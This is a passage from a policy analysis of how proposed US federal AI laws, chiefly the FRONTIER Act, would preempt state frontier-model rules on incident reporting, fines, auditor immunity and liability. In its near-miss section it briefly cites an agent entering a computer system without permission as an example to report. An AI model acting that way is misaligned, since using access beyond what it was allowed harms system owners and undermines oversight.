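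One federal report with copies to the states could satisfy both sides. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports. But the bill sets no deadline for the Under Secretary to forward a report, so a state might wait weeks even if the developer meets its 72-hour limit. The copy also goes to the attorney general rather than to the people who run the state's computer systems or hospitals, and the bill does not make clear whether the attorney general may share it with them.

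It would be better for the federal system to send copies automatically and give most recipients less detail. An affected state could get a short notice within hours that names the system involved, when the incident happened and what to switch off. The technical account of how the model got in could stay with the federal office and the few state officials who need it. This would keep most of the security benefit of having a single recipient, though some states would no doubt complain that the notices left out too much.

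Congress could also achieve most of this without barring any state rules. Since California and Illinois can already accept equivalent federal reports, a good federal reporting duty might be enough to end duplicate reporting in those states. In mid-2026 Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, proposed a separate bill on federal incident reporting. PYMNTS reported that he thought separating it from broader AI legislation could improve its chances of bipartisan support. That seems right, since reporting is one of the few parts of AI policy on which the House sponsors and all three states already largely agree.

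### Near misses

The revisions to the FRONTIER Act that Trahan summarized in November 2026 add near-miss reporting. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because a safeguard held or someone was lucky. Depending on how the final text defines a near miss, the new duty could cover a case like the Medicare breach without anyone having to argue about "loss of control".

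Near misses are also much better for learning, because there are more of them. If incidents happen independently, a yearly count of *N* varies by roughly √*N* through chance alone. With 4 serious incidents a year, the count varies by about 2, or half the total, so nobody could tell whether a new safeguard had cut the risk by 30%. With 100 near misses, it varies by about 10, so a 30% fall would be fairly visible. Aviation has learned from near misses for decades, and NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976.

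A developer that looks hard for near misses will report more of them than one that doesn't, so a regulator that treated a high count as a bad mark would soon receive fewer reports. The definition of a near miss has to be concrete. "Any event that could have caused harm" would bring the office too many reports of trivial bugs, whereas an engineer can recognize "an agent entered a computer system it had no permission to enter."

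Section 9(a)(3) of the July bill also stops states from requiring reports of "other events" in a model's development, training, evaluation or release that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm, which would include many near misses. The July bill required no reports federally, so the reporting duty added in November is more important than it may look. The duty would begin to fill the gap for frontier models, but smaller models would still not be covered unless the sponsors also narrowed the bar on state requirements or extended the federal duty to those models' developers.

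## Liability for harm under each kind of clause

Federal preemption could affect three kinds of liability. Governments can fine developers for breaking safety statutes, even if nobody is harmed. Injured people can sue under general law, usually for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or product liability (which covers defective products and missing warnings), and a developer that reported the accident on time can still owe them money. State legislatures can also write liability rules specifically for AI, which may make developers easier or harder to sue.

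### Fines for breaking a safety law

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Who can sue for it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
| June 2026 draft | $1 million per violation per day | US and state attorneys general |
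| FRONTIER Act, safety duties | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 a day | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | US Attorney General |

A person who willfully breaks an emergency order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

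The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the June draft's fines may be weaker than the states', because the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. For a single long violation, though, the federal fines look heavier. If a developer published its safety framework 30 days late, the FRONTIER Act would allow a fine of up to $30 million. SB 53 would allow at most $1 million, unless California's attorney general persuaded a court that each day was a separate violation. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, $30 million is 6% of a year's revenue and $1 million is 0.2%.

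States would have less control over the federal fines than over their own. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a state attorney general normally has to notify the Justice Department before suing. The U.S. Attorney General may then join the case or file a separate one. A separate federal case stops the state's case on every violation they share, and the state's case resumes only if the federal one ends without a binding decision on the merits. A state also can't sue over violations that a pending federal case already covers.

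Suppose California sues a developer for $40 million in March over an incident the developer never reported. In May the Justice Department sues over the same incident and soon agrees to a court judgment of $200,000, which would probably end California's case. The rule sensibly aims to keep a company from paying twice for one breach. Congress could achieve that and still let the state's case resume after a year, or require the judge to hear the state's objections before approving a settlement.

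A state suing under its own law would avoid these limits. Under a federal floor, California could bring a case under SB 53 whatever the Justice Department did. Under the 2025 moratorium, neither government could have fined a developer for breaching the kind of duty SB 53 imposes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the result depends on the word "new" in "new substantive obligation". If it refers to time, SB 53's fines would continue. If it refers to content, a state might still copy the federal duties word for word and attach its own fines, since a fine for breaking an existing duty is arguably not a new obligation. States would then have roughly the same power to sue that they kept in banking after *Cuomo*.

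### What the savings clauses protect

Fines go to the government, so injured people depend on private lawsuits for compensation. Supporters of preemption usually promise to preserve those lawsuits by exempting "generally applicable" law, but the 2025 moratorium shows that such an exemption can be badly drafted.

Under *HR 1*, as the U.S. House of Representatives passed it, a state could not impose a "civil liability" requirement on AI unless the requirement came from federal law or from a general law that treated AI the same way as other systems with "comparable functions". The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that technology-neutral laws, such as consumer protection laws, appeared to be exempt.

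But the House text joins the conditions with "and". Read literally, an exempt law also had to have the "primary purpose and effect" of removing obstacles to AI or streamlining procedures for its adoption. Negligence law has no such purpose. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned Senate Commerce Committee memo, objected instead to the "comparable functions" test. It called the test an "unsolvable paradox" because AI often replaces a person rather than another machine, and argued that the exception for general laws therefore protected no laws. A program that misreads a scan, for instance, does a radiologist's job, so there may be no similar software to compare it with. The memo predicted that the moratorium would block suits over wrongful deaths and defective products.

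The drafting was poor, but the memo probably overstates the result. Negligence law needs an exception only if it is a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. The Supreme Court had read similar words in the boating statute to cover only what legislatures and agencies enact, although that statute also had a clause preserving common law claims. A developer could reply that Congress would not have mentioned civil liability if it meant to leave lawsuits alone. The injured person could answer that Congress meant liability statutes written for AI.

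Some of the memo's examples are also weak. The memo claims that a self-driving car could ignore speed limits, but a court could easily compare the car's software with ordinary cruise control. The Reason Foundation's *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain* discusses a better comparison, *Lemmon v. Snap*. In that case, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat's owner over an app design that allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The same kind of claim could apply to an app with or without AI. Even so, injured people might have spent years in court before learning whether they could sue.

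The 2026 House bills are less likely to block private lawsuits. The June draft expressly preserved common law remedies. The FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". It doesn't mention the common law, but ordinary negligence law fits that description.

The harder cases involve laws that are general in form but respond to AI. Tennessee's law on imitating musicians' voices covers any technology, although the state plainly passed it because of AI. Bullock (2025) found no court decisions that help much in predicting how judges would classify such a law (*AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*). Judge-made rules raise a similar problem. Suppose a state supreme court rules, in a case about a frontier model, that reasonable care includes an outside test for help with biological weapons. The court would be applying general negligence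 law, but the developer would say the court had created a new audit duty for AI.

### Could a court still find a conflict?

The FRONTIER Act's savings clause begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only section 9. A developer could still argue that a lawsuit conflicts with the federal duties elsewhere in the bill. In *Geier*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the airbag suit despite a savings clause of this kind.

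The most likely test would be a lawsuit over a model that an IVO had reviewed. Suppose the IVO finds that the model meets the bill's standard because its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model later helps someone attack a water system, and the victims sue the developer for releasing it with poor safeguards. The developer could argue that Congress chose how to balance benefits and risks, and that a jury should not weigh them differently.

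The victims should usually win that argument. The bill doesn't make the auditor's approval a federal decision, and it doesn't protect developers from lawsuits after a favorable review. In *Wyeth*, the FDA itself had approved the label, and that did not block the claim. A developer would have a stronger defense if it were following an emergency order. If the Commerce Secretary suspended a model, for example, a customer probably couldn't win damages for the lost service, because the developer could not both obey the order and keep its promise to the customer.

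Congress could remove most of the doubt by replacing "this section" with "this Act" and adding that compliance with federal duties is not a complete defense.

### Using a blocked safety law as evidence

Preemption could weaken private suits even if the savings clause works perfectly. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself or as evidence of it, provided the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In California, it can create a presumption of negligence. If a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework and a catastrophe followed, the victims could point to a breach of SB 53, but they could lose that argument if SB 53 were preempted.

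They probably couldn't do so if federal law had blocked that part of SB 53, because a court would then be enforcing the statute indirectly. A lawyer might still offer the statute as evidence for a narrower purpose, such as showing that a precaution was practical or that the developer knew about the danger. The judge could exclude it if it seemed likely to mislead the jury. The FRONTIER Act does not address the question.

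It does offer victims a partial substitute, since they could cite breaches of the federal duties instead. The moratorium had no equivalent. Victims could still have cited other developers' voluntary practices, but a company can more easily defend departing from industry practice than breaking a law.

Victims would also lose information. A plaintiff has to describe a plausible case before a court will order a company to hand over its files, and published frameworks and audit summaries can supply the facts needed to do that.

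### Immunity for licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, leaves developers open to lawsuits but gives a licensed IVO immunity from state and federal claims over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. The annual compliance auditors under section 4 get this immunity only if they are licensed IVOs assessing the model.

The only exception is a federal suit for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that term from the law that protects makers of vaccines and treatments during public health emergencies. The auditor must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, without justification, and despite an obvious risk that was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Carelessness and ordinary recklessness do not meet this standard.

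Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. They could not demand the auditor's documents until a judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss. An auditor that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules would not be liable as a matter of law.

The immunity has some odd results. If an auditor carelessly missed a flaw in a model and the model then contributed to 60 deaths, the families could sue the developer but not the auditor. If the same flaw hurt ten people and did little property damage, the harm would fall below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, and the auditor would probably have no immunity. If a cyberattack destroyed $3 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the auditor even if it had lied, because the exception to immunity covers only deaths and serious injuries.

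The best argument for giving auditors immunity is that hardly anyone would audit a frontier model without it. A firm that earns a few million dollars from an audit can't insure itself against a trillion-dollar catastrophe. If the biggest accounting firms and the best small laboratories stayed out, developers would probably have worse auditors to choose from.

That is a better argument for limiting damages than for near-total immunity. Congress could cap an auditor's liability at several times its fee. Under the bill as drafted, a careless auditor mainly risks losing its license. The bill forbids auditors to make material misrepresentations but sets no fine, though general federal law makes it a crime to lie to the government. No state could fill the gap with its own lawsuits, so the bill imposes one-way preemption for auditors, even though it mostly avoids doing so on liability.

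### Strict liability in one state, a shield in another

One state might make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their frontier models, so victims could recover damages without proving carelessness. Another might protect developers from such suits if they published a safety framework and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

| Federal clause | State that adds strict liability | State that adds a shield |
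|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Victims can't use the rule for ten years | Shield stands |
| June 2026 draft | Rule probably stands for released models; blocked for three years for harm during development | Shield stands |
| FRONTIER Act | Rule probably stands | Shield stands |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, 2026 draft | Rule probably blocked | Shield stands, but only against state claims |
| SAFE AI Act outline, as a federal floor | Rule stands if Congress rules out implied preemption | Shield stands |

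The moratorium is the clearest example of one-way preemption. It lists civil liability among the requirements that states may not impose specifically on AI, so it would block the strict liability rule. The shield would survive because it removes liability, a "legal impediment" of the kind the moratorium allows states to remove. The bar on documentation requirements probably wouldn't block the shield either, since developers have to publish a framework only if they want its protection.

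The FRONTIER Act treats the two states more evenly. Strict liability doesn't require disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report, so it falls outside the three subjects closed to the states. But it does target AI developers, so the savings clause for general law wouldn't protect it from an argument about implied conflict. The second state could also repeal its shield, because restoring ordinary negligence law would not add an obligation on any of the three subjects.

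States might use liability to encourage audits that the bill stops them from requiring. A legislature could offer the shield only to developers that pass an outside biological test. No developer would have to take the test, but one that refused would face more lawsuits. A court might accept this as a reward, or it might follow the slaughterhouse case and decide that it works as a command, especially if the shield is large.

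A federal floor would keep safety duties in force after a state cut its own, but it wouldn't require the state to let victims sue in its courts. To guarantee that victims could sue, Congress would have to create a federal right to damages, since *Murphy* suggests it can't order states to preserve their own law.

### Liability bills in 2025 and 2026

Illinois considered a version of the shield in SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). The bill would have protected a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) relayed a Wired report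 that OpenAI supported the bill. The shield covered harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

In May, Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reported that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She said the company had testified for SB 3444 for other reasons and that people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for approval. This explanation is a little hard to accept, since the safe harbor was the bill's main benefit to developers. The Assembly's record last shows SB 3444 in committee in March, with its deadline extended to April 24. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which became law in July.

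The shield would also have ended if federal law imposed overlapping requirements on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act limits state safety rules, but it would probably have triggered that clause and so could have restored victims' right to sue in Illinois.

Anthropic had backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, according to Fortune (2026). The bill, still pending in April 2026, would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked that rule, whereas the FRONTIER Act expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from AI.

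In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield developers from some suits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers disclose how the tools work. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability law. Both bills went to committee, and neither had become law by early December 2026.

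Senator Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would create a duty of care and let federal officials, states and private parties sue, according to the National Law Review. It would also preserve general law, including the common law. A state law shielding developers from liability would not protect them from the draft's federal claims. The bill could therefore help victims in states with such laws more than a federal floor that creates no right to sue.

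### When meeting the rules should be enough

Niedermeyer defended OpenAI's support for SB 3444 as a step "toward harmonization with emerging national standards". The argument for a shield applies the same idea to the courts. A developer that does what legislators require of careful developers should be able to release a model without worrying that a jury will later require more. Otherwise, different juries could set different standards for the same model, which would bring back the patchwork through lawsuits.

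That argument is reasonable where a regulator sets a demanding standard and examines the particular risk, but weak where a developer only has to publish its own framework, because the developer would choose the standard that protects it. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because its approach to corporate liability was so weak.

Opponents of liability shields make an economic argument as well as a moral one. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee memo, Demand Progress and other groups say that "holding companies accountable when they cause harm" ultimately encourages innovation and adoption. The memo also asks why technology companies should be the only industry with such protection. But vaccine makers and some other industries already have partial immunity, although Congress usually gave the people they harmed another source of compensation.

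Liability can make companies careful, though less reliably for the worst disasters. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of an accident by *d*, the accident would do harm *H*, victims have a chance *q* of winning in court, and the developer can pay at most *A*. The precaution saves the developer an expected

*q* × *d* × min(*H*, *A*).

Suppose a precaution costs $20 million, the developer can pay at most $50 billion, and victims have an even chance of winning in court. If the precaution cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, it saves society an expected $100 million and the developer $50 million, so the developer has good reason to buy it. If it instead cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, it still saves society $100 million, but it saves the developer only $2.5 million in damages, because the company would go bankrupt before it could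 pay everyone.

A shield would remove the incentive in the first case, unless skipping the precaution counted as reckless. In the second case the incentive was already too weak, so the country would need safety duties that apply before an accident. These cases are a good reason to keep both private suits and safety statutes, and they make Cruz's reliance on existing law much less convincing for catastrophic risk.

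Congress could still limit liability if it made sure that somebody would pay for the harm. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, owners of nuclear reactors carry private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a limit. A similar law for frontier AI could cap damages for developers that pass a thorough federal review and pay into a common fund. The official synopsis of SB 3444 doesn't mention a fund.
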